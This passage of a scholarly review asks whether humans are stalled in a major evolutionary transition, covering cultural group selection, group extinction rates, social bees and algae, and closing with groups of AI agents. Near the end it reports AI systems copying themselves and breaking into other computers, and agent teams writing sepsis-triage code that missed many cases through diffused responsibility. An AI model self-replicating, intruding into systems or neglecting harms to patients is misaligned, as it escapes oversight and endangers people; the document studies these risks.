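A high *F*<sub>ST</sub> is not always good for groups either. The threshold assumes that each cooperator adds the same amount whatever the others do. *Why cultural distance can promote, or impede, group-beneficial outcomes* (Beheim and Bell 2024) extends the theory to cases where this is false, including cases where a mixture of behaviours is stable. Suppose a village does best when half its people fish and half farm. With a high *F*<sub>ST</sub>, some villages would have too many fishers and others too many farmers, and they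 would all do worse than villages with an even mix.

### Whom the herders think they should help

Handley and Mathew also tested whether people feel more obliged to help those who share their culture than to help others, as they should if competition between culturally different groups shaped norms of cooperation. Participants heard 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock, and said whether the character had acted rightly. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group.

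As predicted, the estimated chance that a participant would approve of cooperating fell by nearly half when *F*<sub>ST</sub> between the two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15. Geographical distance had no significant effect of its own. The effects of distance and *F*<sub>ST</sub> are hard to separate because the two had a correlation of 0.93, but Handley and Mathew reasonably point out that norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, and differences in those norms had the weakest correlation with distance, at 0.63.

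A more serious limitation is that the analysis assigned the same *F*<sub>ST</sub> value, an average over all six pairs of peoples, to nearly everyone who heard about a stranger from another people. The result therefore mostly shows that participants favoured their own people over outsiders, which many theories would predict. It provides little evidence about whether they favoured similar outsiders over less similar ones.

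In the one specific pair of peoples the study included, cooperation did not follow cultural similarity. Rendille participants approved of cooperating with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although they had more in common culturally with other Rendille. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out these norms by discussion, which is close to how Powers and colleagues explain good institutions.

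Handley and Mathew have a better argument, based on whom the herders' norms protect from raids. Turkana norms forbid raids on nearly a million other Turkana but encourage raids on neighbouring peoples. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace. Handley and Mathew argue that if people simply adopted rules that benefited them, the Turkana would have extended the ban on raiding to their neighbours.

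A sceptic could reply that peace needs both sides to agree, and each has reason to fear that the other will break the agreement. The Turkana can punish a Turkana raider, but they cannot punish a Samburu raider in the same way. This would explain, without any selection between groups, why the ban on raiding stops at the edge of the group, but not how so many Turkana came to share rules and enforce them.

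The study also measured what people approve of at a single point in time and did not follow groups as they won and lost. Handley and Mathew regard research on business firms as the most direct support for cultural group selection so far, because it found that stronger competition between firms increased cooperation within them. But managers and workers might have become more cooperative in response to the competition, without less cooperative firms failing.

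### How often groups disappear

The best-known figures on how often human groups die out come from New Guinea. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' records of these extinctions to estimate how quickly selection between groups could spread a custom. They concluded that a single custom that benefits groups would take about 500 to 1,000 years to reach most groups in a region.

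Among the Mae Enga, a highland people of New Guinea, about 35 per cent of men died in war and some 18 per cent of clans disappeared in each generation of 25 years, according to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Across the New Guinean peoples in the sample, the rate of disappearance ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, cite the same research for a lower overall figure of 10 per cent.

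Even at these rates, change is slow, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a tenth of clans have a useful custom. Clans with the custom never disappear, 16.7 per cent of the others disappear each generation, and the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a fifth per generation, and the custom reaches 90 per cent of clans after about 24 generations, or 600 years. If the extinction rate is 10 per cent, this takes a little over 1,000 years.

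Both figures assume that the custom protects a clan completely. If it only halves the risk of disappearing, the first figure rises from 600 years to about 1,150. Clans also die out because of disease, bad luck or poor land, and those losses help the custom spread only if it makes them less likely.

Five hundred years is fast compared with genetic evolution, and several customs can spread at once. But group extinction is too slow to explain institutions that became common within a few decades. It could have contributed to the growth of societies over the past 12,000 years, the period Carmel studied.

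A further difficulty, according to Turchin, is that most of this turnover happens among very small groups. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, and so many could hardly have survived if whole peoples often wiped one another out. Mae Enga clans fight other clans that share their language and many of their customs. Turchin concludes that cultural group selection in New Guinea is very weak despite the constant war. He uses this to explain why large states never developed there, even though its farming is almost as old as that of the Middle East.

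Together with the Kenyan figures, this suggests a general problem for the theory. Selection between groups requires that groups at the same scale both differ enough and disappear often enough. Clans can disappear often but differ little from one another, while peoples differ much more but seldom disappear. Sterelny raises a similar problem about which forager groups could have competed, and these figures give it some support, although they come from different continents.

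Whole peoples sometimes replace one another. Turchin contrasts New Guinea's mountains and forests with the Eurasian steppe, where speakers of Iranian, then Turkic and Mongolic languages spread across thousands of kilometres of open grassland. Farming had similar effects in some regions. Zhang and Mace report about 6,000 languages today, down from an estimated 12,000 to 20,000 before farming spread. In Malawi, Bantu-speaking farmers from the west replaced almost all the earlier population.

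In other places people changed their way of life without being replaced. Ancient DNA suggests that hunter-gatherers around the Baltic took up farming with little immigration. Where farmers replaced foragers, they may have done so because they had more food and more children, whether or not they also cooperated better.

### What new groups inherit

Turnover spreads a custom only if new groups keep it, and there is good evidence that they often do. According to Zhang and Mace, cultural groups split and develop new customs while keeping some of the old ones, so researchers can draw family trees of cultures much as biologists do for species. In 1995, Guglielmino and colleagues compared 47 cultural traits across 277 African societies and found that customs of family and kinship followed language groups closely, as they would if societies had inherited them along with their languages. House types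 and the division of labour between the sexes had spread more readily between neighbours.

A family tree of this kind is evidence of inheritance, but it does not show that selection occurred. Two daughter societies may both keep their parent's marriage rules even if those rules did not affect how either society fared.

### Migration and copying

Sceptics often argue that people move between groups too freely for differences between groups to last. If one group has 80 per cent cooperators, an equally large one has 20 per cent, and they exchange a tenth of their members at random each generation, *F*<sub>ST</sub> falls from 0.36 to 0.23 after one generation and to about 0.004 after ten, if nothing else changes. Genetic differences between neighbours disappear in this way, but cultural differences survive to the extent that newcomers change their behaviour to fit in.

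Wilson replies that movement need not be random. In some models, individuals leave groups that have too few altruists, which can increase the differences between groups. He cites experiments on water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds and streams. Females gathered around docile males and avoided aggressive ones, which allowed docile males to persist even though aggressive males did better in every group that contained both. People can also leave selfish groups, but selfish people have reason to join generous ones, so the effect of movement depends on whether generous groups can keep them out.

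It is less clear which side copying supports. A successful rule can spread much faster when villages copy it from their neighbours than when clans without it have to die out first, so the estimate of 500 to 1,000 years does not apply to copying. But copying also removes the differences that selection needs, because once every village has the rule, it no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others. Less successful groups also typically adopt only some of a successful group's traits, as Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) argue using religious syncretism, the blending of beliefs from different religions. Cultural group selection might not explain why these groups take one trait and leave another.

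Few researchers deny that selection between human groups happens, and they disagree mainly about how large a role it played. *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, a reply by supporters of the theory to commentaries on their review of the evidence, reports that most commentators accept some role for cultural group selection, though some are much more sceptical.

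Asking whether competition between groups was strong enough by itself may also be a mistake, since in the models of *Super-Additive Cooperation* (2024) it worked far better when combined with repeated interaction. Efferson and colleagues found that the strategies that evolved under both were cooperative within the group and uncooperative towards outsiders. Participants in a one-shot experiment in Papua New Guinea behaved the same way. This is consistent with both processes having mattered in human history, but people could also have learned such habits from living among groups that distrust one another.

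### Strong selection without new individuals

Cultural group selection could be much stronger than these figures suggest and still leave societies far from becoming individuals. This is partly because *F*<sub>ST</sub> for norms describes what people believe, while a transition in individuality depends on how they reproduce. The largest value among the Kenyan peoples, 0.215, is close to the relatedness of half-siblings, but two Turkana who agree about everything still have separate children and herds, and may be almost unrelated genetically.

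Waring and Wood's second measure of a transition, the share of variation in individual fitness that lies between groups, comes closer to what matters. Suppose people in one society have five surviving children on average and people in another of the same size have four, with a standard deviation of 2 within each. After three generations at these rates, the first society will be almost twice as large as the second, which is very strong selection by historical standards. But the variance between the societies is 0.25 and the variance within them is 4, so only about 6 per cent of the variation in fitness lies between the societies.

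Selection between groups might favour norms that reduce this variation. Wilson, like Richard Alexander, thinks that monogamy spread this way, because societies that let powerful men take several wives tend to be unstable. But monogamy limits only one form of reproductive competition.

Handley and Mathew count growth, migration and copying as ways for a successful norm to spread. That is reasonable, but none of the three requires a society to produce other societies like itself, as a new kind of individual would have to.

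When a Mae Enga clan in New Guinea loses a war badly enough to disappear, most of its members scatter and join other clans where they have relatives. In a study of cultural group selection, this counts as an extinction, but those members are still alive and can raise children in their new clans, whereas an animal's cells die with it.

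## Whether a transition can be stalled

A transition can stall only if it has a path to follow, a direction along that path and something blocking further change. Stearns assumes all three when he asks whether humans are stalled in one.

Natural selection favours changes that help their bearers now, whatever those changes lead to later, so it doesn't direct species towards individuality. West and colleagues make this point about hosts and the microbes that live in them. A host that keeps fewer kinds of microbe may end up with more cooperative ones, but selection favours the habit only if it helps the host straight away. Leaf-cutter ants, for example, remove foreign fungus from their gardens because mixed fungi grow less well. As a by-product, this brings the interests of the ants and their own fungus closer together. If the next step towards individuality brings no immediate benefit, a species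 can stay where it is indefinitely, even if nothing is blocking it.

### Three readings of the same facts

Supporters and critics of the idea of a human transition agree on many of the facts. People cooperate with strangers, specialize and rely on one another, but they can also move between societies and compete over how many children they have. Carmel believes a transition is under way, as do Waring and Wood. Stearns suggested that it has halted. Human social life may instead be a stable way of living that will not lead to a transition. West and colleagues allow for this when they write that "not all cooperative groups are en route to major transitions."

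A photograph of a car can't show whether it is moving, broken down or parked, and a description of present-day societies has the same limitation. To tell the readings apart, researchers would need to follow some measure of integration over time. It could be Waring and Wood's second index, the share of variation in fitness that lies between groups, or how much worse people do when they leave their own society. The readings predict different things:

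| Reading | Integration so far | If the supposed obstacle disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Under way | Still rising | No obstacle to remove |
| Halted | Rose, then levelled off when the obstacle appeared | Would start rising again |
| Stable | May have risen before levelling off | No lasting change |

A continuing rise would support the view that a transition is under way. If the rise levelled off, the transition might have stalled, or societies might have reached a stable state. The only way to tell would be to see whether the rise resumed after the suspected obstacle was removed.

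The answer also depends on when the transition began. Davison and colleagues think that early human communities and their traditions passed a threshold of individuality between 2 and 2.5 million years ago and have become more individual since. If they are right, the few thousand years since farming began are too short to show much about whether the transition has stalled.

### Bees that stayed part way

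Some bees have lived in simple societies for far longer than humans have existed. In *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees with Only Two Origins*, Rehan, Leys and Schwarz (2012) used DNA from 70 species to build a family tree of carpenter bees and their relatives, and inferred from the habits of living species how their ancestors lived. The common ancestor was probably already social about 100 million years ago, with at most about three females in a nest. Since then, worker castes committed to helping for life have evolved only twice, and at least four lineages have gone back to living alone.

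The group that includes honeybees became eusocial no more than 10 million years after separating from its solitary relatives, whereas the carpenter bees' relatives took at least 55 million years to evolve a worker caste. Rehan and colleagues conclude that time alone doesn't explain the difference, and that true castes need a rare combination of circumstances. In the two species with such castes, harsh conditions may have made it hard both to leave the nest and to live long enough to take it over.

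*Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions* (Chenoweth, Tierney and colleagues, 2007) covers one branch of this family tree, the allodapine bees, which have been social for more than 40 million years with no known return to solitary life. Yet their colonies rarely have more than ten females, and in nearly all species every female can breed alone. One African species had seemed to have returned to solitary life, but more than half of the 52 nests the team examined contained several females.

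They attribute this to allodapines raising their young in open tunnels, where predators can reach them. A lone mother has to leave the nest unguarded whenever she looks for food. A daughter who stays can protect her siblings and may later inherit the nest, since, as *Microbial Evolution in Allodapine Bees* explains, females never lose the ability to lay eggs. A daughter who became sterile would give up that chance. So there are good reasons for these bees to live together without evolving sterile workers.

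Rehan and colleagues describe the rarity of castes as evidence of high "barriers", which sounds more like a halt than a stable state. But if every species that lacks the unusual conditions that produce a caste counts as stalled, then nearly every social animal is stalled, and the term doesn't distinguish humans from most of the others.

Sumner, Favreau and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular patterns and processes in evolving sociality*, likewise treat simple insect societies as stable states. They also suggest that becoming a superorganism may require abrupt genetic changes, in which case a species with a simple society might not be partway there. The evidence is mixed. *Sociality sculpts similar patterns of molecular evolution in two independently evolved lineages* (2021) compared 16 bee species and found that certain genetic changes were more extensive in the more social ones, as expected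 if complexity builds up gradually. This makes it reasonable to speak of a partial transition, but it doesn't show that the simpler species are still moving toward a complete one.

Some simple societies did evolve into advanced ones. According to *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees*, honeybees and stingless bees separately evolved advanced societies from an ancestor with simpler ones. But if Boomsma is right, no open society has ever made a major transition. A single superorganism with an open society among its ancestors would refute this claim. A single counterexample could also refute the link that West and colleagues found between such transitions and clones or strictly monogamous families.

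Both patterns are unpromising for humans. But the other species had nothing like human culture, so their record can't rule out a cultural route. The bees also had tens of millions of years to change, and 12,000 years without progress would hardly show up in their history.

This evidence also has a selection problem. Any species that lives in a simple society today has, by definition, not moved to a more complex one, so a survey of such species will make simple societies look more stable than they are. Rehan and colleagues partly avoid this by starting from a common ancestor and asking what became of its descendants.

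### Measuring a partial transition

McShea compares humans only with completed transitions, so he does not address whether the human transition could be incomplete. He does say that humans don't look "like they are even on the same road", but his two alternative conclusions leave open whether the transition has stalled. If societies have made little progress and selection on them is weak, they could be either halted or stable. If they have become individuals by a different route, there may have been no stall.

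McShea suggests that anyone who takes a partial transition seriously could measure how far it has gone. He had earlier devised a scale of "minor transitions", the smaller steps between one major transition and the next, and he illustrates it with green algae. *Chlamydomonas* lives as a single cell. Its relative *Gonium* reaches the first level because its cells form a group. *Volvox* reaches the second because it has two types of cell, and the third because some of its cells form an outer shell that, much like a tissue, is larger than a cell but smaller than the whole organism.

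Where a country belongs on this scale depends on already disputed questions. It reaches the third level if occupations that people learn count as different types of member and hospitals and ministries count as tissues, but it doesn't reach the first if its people have so many ties to outsiders that it isn't a distinct thing.

The scale also measures position, not movement. *Volvox* is higher than *Gonium*, but *Gonium* is not on its way to becoming *Volvox*. *Phylotranscriptomics points to multiple independent origins of multicellularity and cellular differentiation* (2021) finds that these algae did not all follow a single path to greater complexity. In the branch that contains both *Gonium* and *Volvox*, many-celled forms arose more than 200 million years ago, according to *Fossil-calibrated molecular clock data enable reconstruction of steps leading to differentiated multicellularity*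 (2024). *Gonium* has therefore had as much time as *Volvox* to become more complex, and biologists don't need to suppose that something stopped it.

Describing a group as "part way" through a transition can conflate two questions, whether its parts work as one body and whether they leave descendants as one unit. Wilmsen and Kost (2026) separate these questions in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*. The cells of a slime mould meet only the first condition. They act together as a slug, but each cell can leave its own descendants and join different partners next time. Wilmsen and Kost found no group that met only the second condition, which suggests that parts may have to merge their functions before they can merge their reproduction.

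This gives supporters of a human transition a reason to take people's growing reliance on one another seriously, since that kind of change would come first. But growing reliance need not lead to further changes. Some bacteria can't make all the nutrients they need, so they form clusters and exchange nutrients. When the missing nutrients become plentiful in their surroundings, the clusters may fall apart and the cells live separately again.

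Wilmsen and Kost also describe tests that researchers could adapt to humans. One is to move a part from one group to another and see whether both do worse. Emigration is a natural version of this test. If people were becoming parts of particular societies, the harm from changing societies should grow over the centuries, after allowing for war, poverty and discrimination. Another test is to compare the family trees of the parts and the wholes. The trees match where parts and wholes always reproduce together, as aphids and the bacteria inside them do. In humans, marriage between peoples would keep the trees from matching.

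They also propose counting how many kinds of group fall into each category and how often studies report a change from one category to another. These counts would give a rough idea of how often groups like ours go on to complete a transition.

### Whether society's control is rising

Carmel tried to make his hypothesis testable by adding predictions. The most striking is that societies will exert more and more control over their members. Carmel reasons that newly joined units have few means of controlling one another, and that groups which develop such means may outdo others. He expects control to rise gradually and to fall suddenly after a conquest, an internal split or a natural disaster. He suggests measuring it by counting new regulations each year. He also predicts that the state will win a growing share of its court cases against individuals, that societies will meet more of people's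 basic needs, and that climate will have less effect on population size.

Carmel leaves these tests to later research, and some of his measures would need more work. If a country adds 1,000 regulations one year and 900 the next, and repeals none, its score falls even though it has more rules. Some rules reduce the state's control, such as a limit on how long the police can hold a suspect without charge. Court results are also hard to interpret, because prosecutors who drop their weak cases will win a larger share of the rest even if the state has gained no power.

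The exception for sudden collapses makes the prediction harder to refute, but a slow and peaceful decline in control would still count against it. Many countries have ended conscription or stopped punishing people for their religion without collapsing first. But modern governments collect far more information about people than earlier ones could. Whether control has risen overall depends on how researchers weigh these changes. Even a clear rise would be weak evidence for a transition, since rulers have reasons of their own to want control.

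Carmel also describes two opposing views of social growth. One is that larger societies give people more safety, education and freedom, and the other is that they take away people's autonomy. He thinks there is plenty of evidence for both and that both fit his hypothesis, because a cell in a body is better protected than a free-living cell and also more tightly controlled. The comparison works well for safety. But if greater freedom fits the hypothesis as well as greater control does, finding greater control does little to support it.

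The idea that complex societies must restrict their members predates Carmel's hypothesis, and Nejad Kourki traces it to Victorian writers such as Herbert Spencer. He answers it with Graeber and Wengrow's argument that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, became complex with less control from above. Carmel, however, thinks that central government may have promoted specialization in the first Mesopotamian cities.

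If Graeber and Wengrow are right, complexity does not make central control inevitable. Their examples are weaker evidence against Carmel's claim that control tends to rise over time, because he expects control to be weak at first. Societies that stayed large and complex for many centuries without becoming more centrally controlled would be stronger evidence against him.

Nejad Kourki also worries that the prediction could be self-fulfilling. People who think that losing their autonomy is a natural consequence of complexity may stop resisting, and governments can use the same idea to justify injustice. He accepts that evidence, not this danger, has to decide whether the prediction is true. But the danger makes the evidence harder to interpret, because control might increase where people believe the prediction, whether or not a transition is taking place. He therefore asks for especially high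 standards of research before anyone accepts the prediction.

### What would count against a stall

Chenoweth and colleagues argue that biologists have framed a related idea, the "point of no return" in insect societies, in a way that is hard to refute, with no clear mechanism to explain why a species could not return to solitary life. The claim that a transition has stalled is also hard to refute when it comes without a measure, a date or an obstacle, because supporters can treat any sign of integration as progress and any lack of it as evidence of the stall.

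Even with a measure, the argument can be circular. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, point out that the features biologists use to recognize a transition, such as a new unit of selection and a new level of inheritance, are all products of the transition. Someone who assumes that a country is an emerging individual, and then cites its laws as an individual's control over its parts, has not shown that the country is one.

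Stearns's own version is more definite because he names an obstacle. McShea quotes him as suggesting that the human transition may have stalled when "group boundaries became fuzzy". If so, boundaries should have been sharper before the stall, and populations that have long had little contact with outsiders should be more integrated than others. Ancient DNA could help show how much people moved between groups before and after farming began.

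Evidence about foragers weakens this version, because people moved often between bands long before farming. Stearns could reply that the tribe was the group in transition, but he would then need evidence that tribes were closed and that their members' reproductive interests were becoming more aligned.

The best candidate for such evidence is the egalitarianism Wilson describes, which may have evened out how many children men had. But the harems of early kings would have made men's chances of having children far less equal, and monogamy later reduced the inequality again in many places. If this is the right measure of progress, the human transition went backwards and then partly recovered, which is more like fluctuation in a stable way of living than a halt on the way to something else.

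The claim that a transition is under way is easier to test. If Waring and Wood are right, their second index should be rising, and a flat record over several centuries would be strong evidence against them. A short record would not be enough, because birth rates fell earlier in some countries than in others, which can widen the differences between countries for a few generations and then narrow them again.

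A modest form of the claim is that humans formed cooperative groups but never turned those groups into individuals. This is true today by West and colleagues' two conditions, and it would become false if people's reproductive interests came to coincide. But it is equally true of slime moulds and birds that help raise one another's young, and biologists don't usually describe either as stalled.

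## Whether the human case says anything about groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents increasingly work in teams, and several writers have asked whether such teams, or people together with their AI systems, could become new individuals, as groups of cells did when they evolved into multicellular organisms.

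In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey argues that a person and a personal AI device could become a single unit of selection if children reliably inherited what was on their parents' devices. In 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg compared a merger of humans and AI with the origin of the complex cell. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Bownds takes Rainey and Hochberg to suggest that competition between cultures could turn into competition between hybrids of culture and AI.

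Szathmáry has also applied the theory of major transitions to AI. With the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, he warned in 2026 that AI systems may soon be able to evolve. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes this as a possible "Life 2.0".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier suggested that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, citing the long growth of human groups from bands to states. But a singleton need not be an individual in the evolutionary sense. Bostrom defines it by who makes the final decisions, and natural selection could not act on a singleton that had no rivals and no offspring.

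### From stalled humans to merging machines

Rainey's argument does not depend on a stalled human transition. He thinks human societies are very unlikely to become individuals, because they don't leave offspring societies as beehives leave offspring colonies. But the idea that humans stalled suggests a more direct argument about AI:

1. Living things that could reproduce alone have repeatedly merged into larger individuals.
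2. Humans began to merge in the same way, but an obstacle stopped them.
3. AI agents don't face that obstacle.
4. So groups of AI agents will merge into larger individuals.

Most of the critics reject the claim that an obstacle stopped humans from merging. If McShea and Nejad Kourki are right that societies rarely reproduce, or Boomsma is right that open societies never make major transitions, humans were not on the way to merging and no obstacle stopped them. Those who explain cooperation by reciprocity and institutions show how people can get many of the benefits of large groups without merging, so the fact that people haven't merged doesn't need a special explanation. Waring and Wood, who think humans are merging, also deny that anything has stopped them.

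Whether AI agents face the same obstacle depends on what stalled the transition in humans. If farming stalled it by bringing distant relatives together, copies of a single model might avoid this problem because they are identical. But Stearns also suggested that group boundaries became fuzzy, and the boundaries of AI teams are even fuzzier. The same model can work in thousands of teams at once, and an operator can break up a team as soon as it finishes a task.

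Living things have repeatedly merged, but this shows only that merging is possible. Many cells and social bees never merged, so even if nothing prevented AI agents from merging, we couldn't conclude that they would.

Evidence from cells and insects alone supports a more limited claim, that a group can evolve as an individual if it leaves offspring groups that resemble it, its members can't gain at one another's expense, and they can no longer reproduce apart from it. This would apply to software as much as to cells, whether or not human societies went through such a transition. Researchers can check whether groups of AI agents meet these conditions by looking at how people build and copy AI systems, rather than forecasting what the groups will become.

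### Letting someone else do the copying

Groups can begin to reproduce before they have evolved a way to do it. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding, because something outside the groups supplies the missing steps in reproduction. He illustrates it with two strains of a bacterium, one that glows red and one that glows green. Researchers put mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose the 30 communities closest to an even mixture, which looks yellow, and took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new communities.

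Green cells grow faster than red ones, and when the researchers chose communities at random, green cells had taken over after 35 rounds. The mixtures survived when the researchers instead chose the yellowest communities. Selection between communities had overcome selection within them, although the bacteria had no way of reproducing as a community.

At first, offspring communities often failed to resemble their parents, because a small sample can contain too many cells of one colour. Rainey expects selection to correct this in time. Suppose one in ten offspring communities resembles its parent, and a mutation that makes red cells interact more with green ones raises the proportion to one in two. Communities with the mutation would soon replace the rest. Eventually, communities might keep their mix of colours without help from the researchers.

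A company could treat teams of agents in the same way. It could run 60 teams, score each team's work as a whole, and set up two copies of each of the best 30. This would be technically easy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes software in which a single file specifies every agent's model, role and tools, and which other agents it can contact. Copying that file reproduces the team's organization far more exactly than settlers reproduced that of their home society.

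An outside power could assign people to groups, forbid migration and make successful groups split, but Rainey thinks this scheme would last only as long as someone enforced it, because the members would still differ genetically and would gain by breaking rules that put them at a disadvantage. Copies of one model don't differ in that way, but a team of copies still depends on someone to set up the next team, unless its agents can obtain computers and start new copies themselves.

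### Three kinds of group

The prospects for a transition differ between copies of one model, agents from rival developers, and people with their AI systems. The weights mentioned in the table below are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds.

| | Copies of one model | Agents of rival developers | People with AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is copied? | The weights, exactly | Each developer's weights, separately | People's genes, and separately the AI's weights |
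| Who selects? | The developer and its customers | Several developers and their customers | Natural selection for people, developers and customers for AI |
| Do whole groups reproduce? | Only if someone copies the team | Only if someone copies the team and every developer keeps its model available | Only if children reliably inherit their parents' AI |
| Can members leave? | Yes, the model can work alone or in other teams | Yes | Yes, while people can switch systems or do without |

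Among groups of AI agents, copies of one model are the closest to a clone, and Gardner and Grafen found that selection within a clonal group disappears. The copies resemble one another far more than people do. But a gene for helping spreads in a clone because the help produces more copies of the gene, whereas one copy of a model helping another doesn't produce more copies of the weights. The number of copies running depends on how much customers use the model and when the developer replaces it. Identical weights are therefore no particular reason to expect evolution to make copies favour one another, though training might still do so.

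Copies of a model may also work for people with opposed interests, whereas the cells of one body never work for rival bodies. For example, a buyer and a seller can use the same model to negotiate with each other, and each will want their copy to get the better price.

Agents from rival developers are more like the unrelated partners that formed the first complex cell. Such partners can merge only if something ties their reproduction together, and almost nothing does that for these agents. For example, even if an airline's booking agent works daily with a travel firm's agent, the airline can replace its own agent, and the developer of the travel firm's agent may still sell more copies of it.

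Rainey proposes to create the missing tie between people and their AI systems by law or custom. Every child would receive a device containing a copy of what is on a parent's device. Families already do this to some extent when they hand down phones and subscriptions. People have long used tools that affect their survival, such as hammers, without merging with them. Rainey answers that AI can learn from its user and respond at once, so the two could come to depend on each other much faster.

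But the proposal has a timing problem, because human generations last two or three decades, while developers replace models every few months. Suppose a girl inherits her mother's assistant at birth, and the developer updates everyone's assistant twice a year. If she has a child at 30, her assistant will have had 60 updates, all shared with other families' assistants. The family would still have its own stored data and settings, but selection could act on these only if they affected how many children people had.

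In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) accepts that present language models don't reproduce together with people. He describes such systems as having "persistence without descent" because they keep improvements through retraining but don't form families of human–AI pairs. They could still influence human evolution by changing the conditions in which people live and have children.

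*The Hermon Moment* (2026) describes AI agents that shared a message board. The conventions and projects they created there outlasted individual agents and affected what later agents did, though some agents disobeyed. Human institutions also outlast their members, but a parliament or a message board does not produce another one just by lasting.

### Companies that copy themselves

Rainey's most practical example is a business. Companies vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company kept its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to another city and hire new people to work with it. The new company would resemble its parent, and competition could then favour the kinds of company that left the most offspring. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence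 Organisations*, Schönfeldt also looks for a transition in organizations that replicate, but notes that it remains unclear how humans and AI lineages could come under such selection.

This is a good answer to the objection that human organizations have no offspring. Rainey also warns that humans would not necessarily be in control just because they created AI. When two microbes formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the subordinate mitochondrion. Similarly, companies might hire and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

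But even if a company reproduced in this way, its employees could still resign, join a competitor or have children with someone who worked elsewhere. By West and colleagues' conditions, they would remain separate individuals, because their reproduction would not depend on the company's success. The AI system might become part of a reproducing company well before the employees did.

### Breeding and going feral

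Today, people usually decide which AI systems to copy. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare this with the domestication of animals in *The Selfish Machine*, but accept that AI could become very dangerous if it went feral, meaning that it reproduced without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't.

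The dispute is about how close AI has come to escaping control. Some regard the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that write modified versions of themselves, as a step towards uncontrolled evolution. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that humans set the coding tests that determine which agents get to produce new versions. He also doesn't think it matters that many different users and companies now do the selecting, since thousands of farmers and dog owners practised selective breeding without a central plan.

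Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can go wrong even while humans control it. Developers judge a complex system by how it behaves in tests, so they can miss rare failures. If a system does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure. Müller and colleagues also report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other computers to do so. They don't regard this as a product of evolution, but think it could make evolution outside human control possible.

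Self-copying is a serious danger, but it isn't evidence that AI agents will merge. A program that spreads by itself competes with other programs for computers, as bacteria compete for food. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect uncontrolled evolution to produce cheating and parasitism, which a transition in individuality has to suppress. They write that the "units and substrates of evolution" might change, and a change of substrate is closer to the broad sense of a major transition. Evolving software could therefore count as a major transition in that sense even if every program remained separate.

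They do mention some trends that look more like merging, such as the growing use of agent teams. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on their paper, replies that living things also become larger and more complex through ordinary evolution, so these trends are not yet evidence of a major transition. It says a close partnership between humans and machines could be a major transition in the future.

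### What incentives and institutions predict

If incentives and institutions explain human cooperation, a group of AI agents may be more like the staff of an office than the cells of a body. What the agents achieve together would then depend on each agent's responsibilities, what each can find out about the others, and the rules they follow. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) cites the literature on major transitions, but it too ends with the institutional question of whether people will build suitable "social infrastructure" for AI.

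The two comparisons lead to different predictions. If a group works because its members share an origin, copies of one model should need little organization. If rules and roles matter more, the same copies should do well under some arrangements and badly under others, and large teams should have more trouble than small ones. Over many generations of AI systems, a transition would also make agents unable to work outside their team, whereas members of an institution can usually leave and work elsewhere.

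Short experiments can test only some of this. The cells of a body work together well partly because selection has acted on bodies for hundreds of millions of years. A newly assembled team of agents has no such history. If it failed to coordinate, that would show that being identical isn't enough, but it wouldn't show what selection between teams might achieve.

### Copies with a common goal

Srinivasan and colleagues tested teams whose members all ran on the same model and had the same goals. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, meeting the first target required treating at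 least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if no one else was treated. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose how far to put safety ahead of cost.

The team had one manager and eight programmers. Each programmer wrote part of the program and had no direct contact with the other programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models.

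Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this mainly to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people failing to act because others might. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. The agents had no conflicting interests that could explain this behavior.

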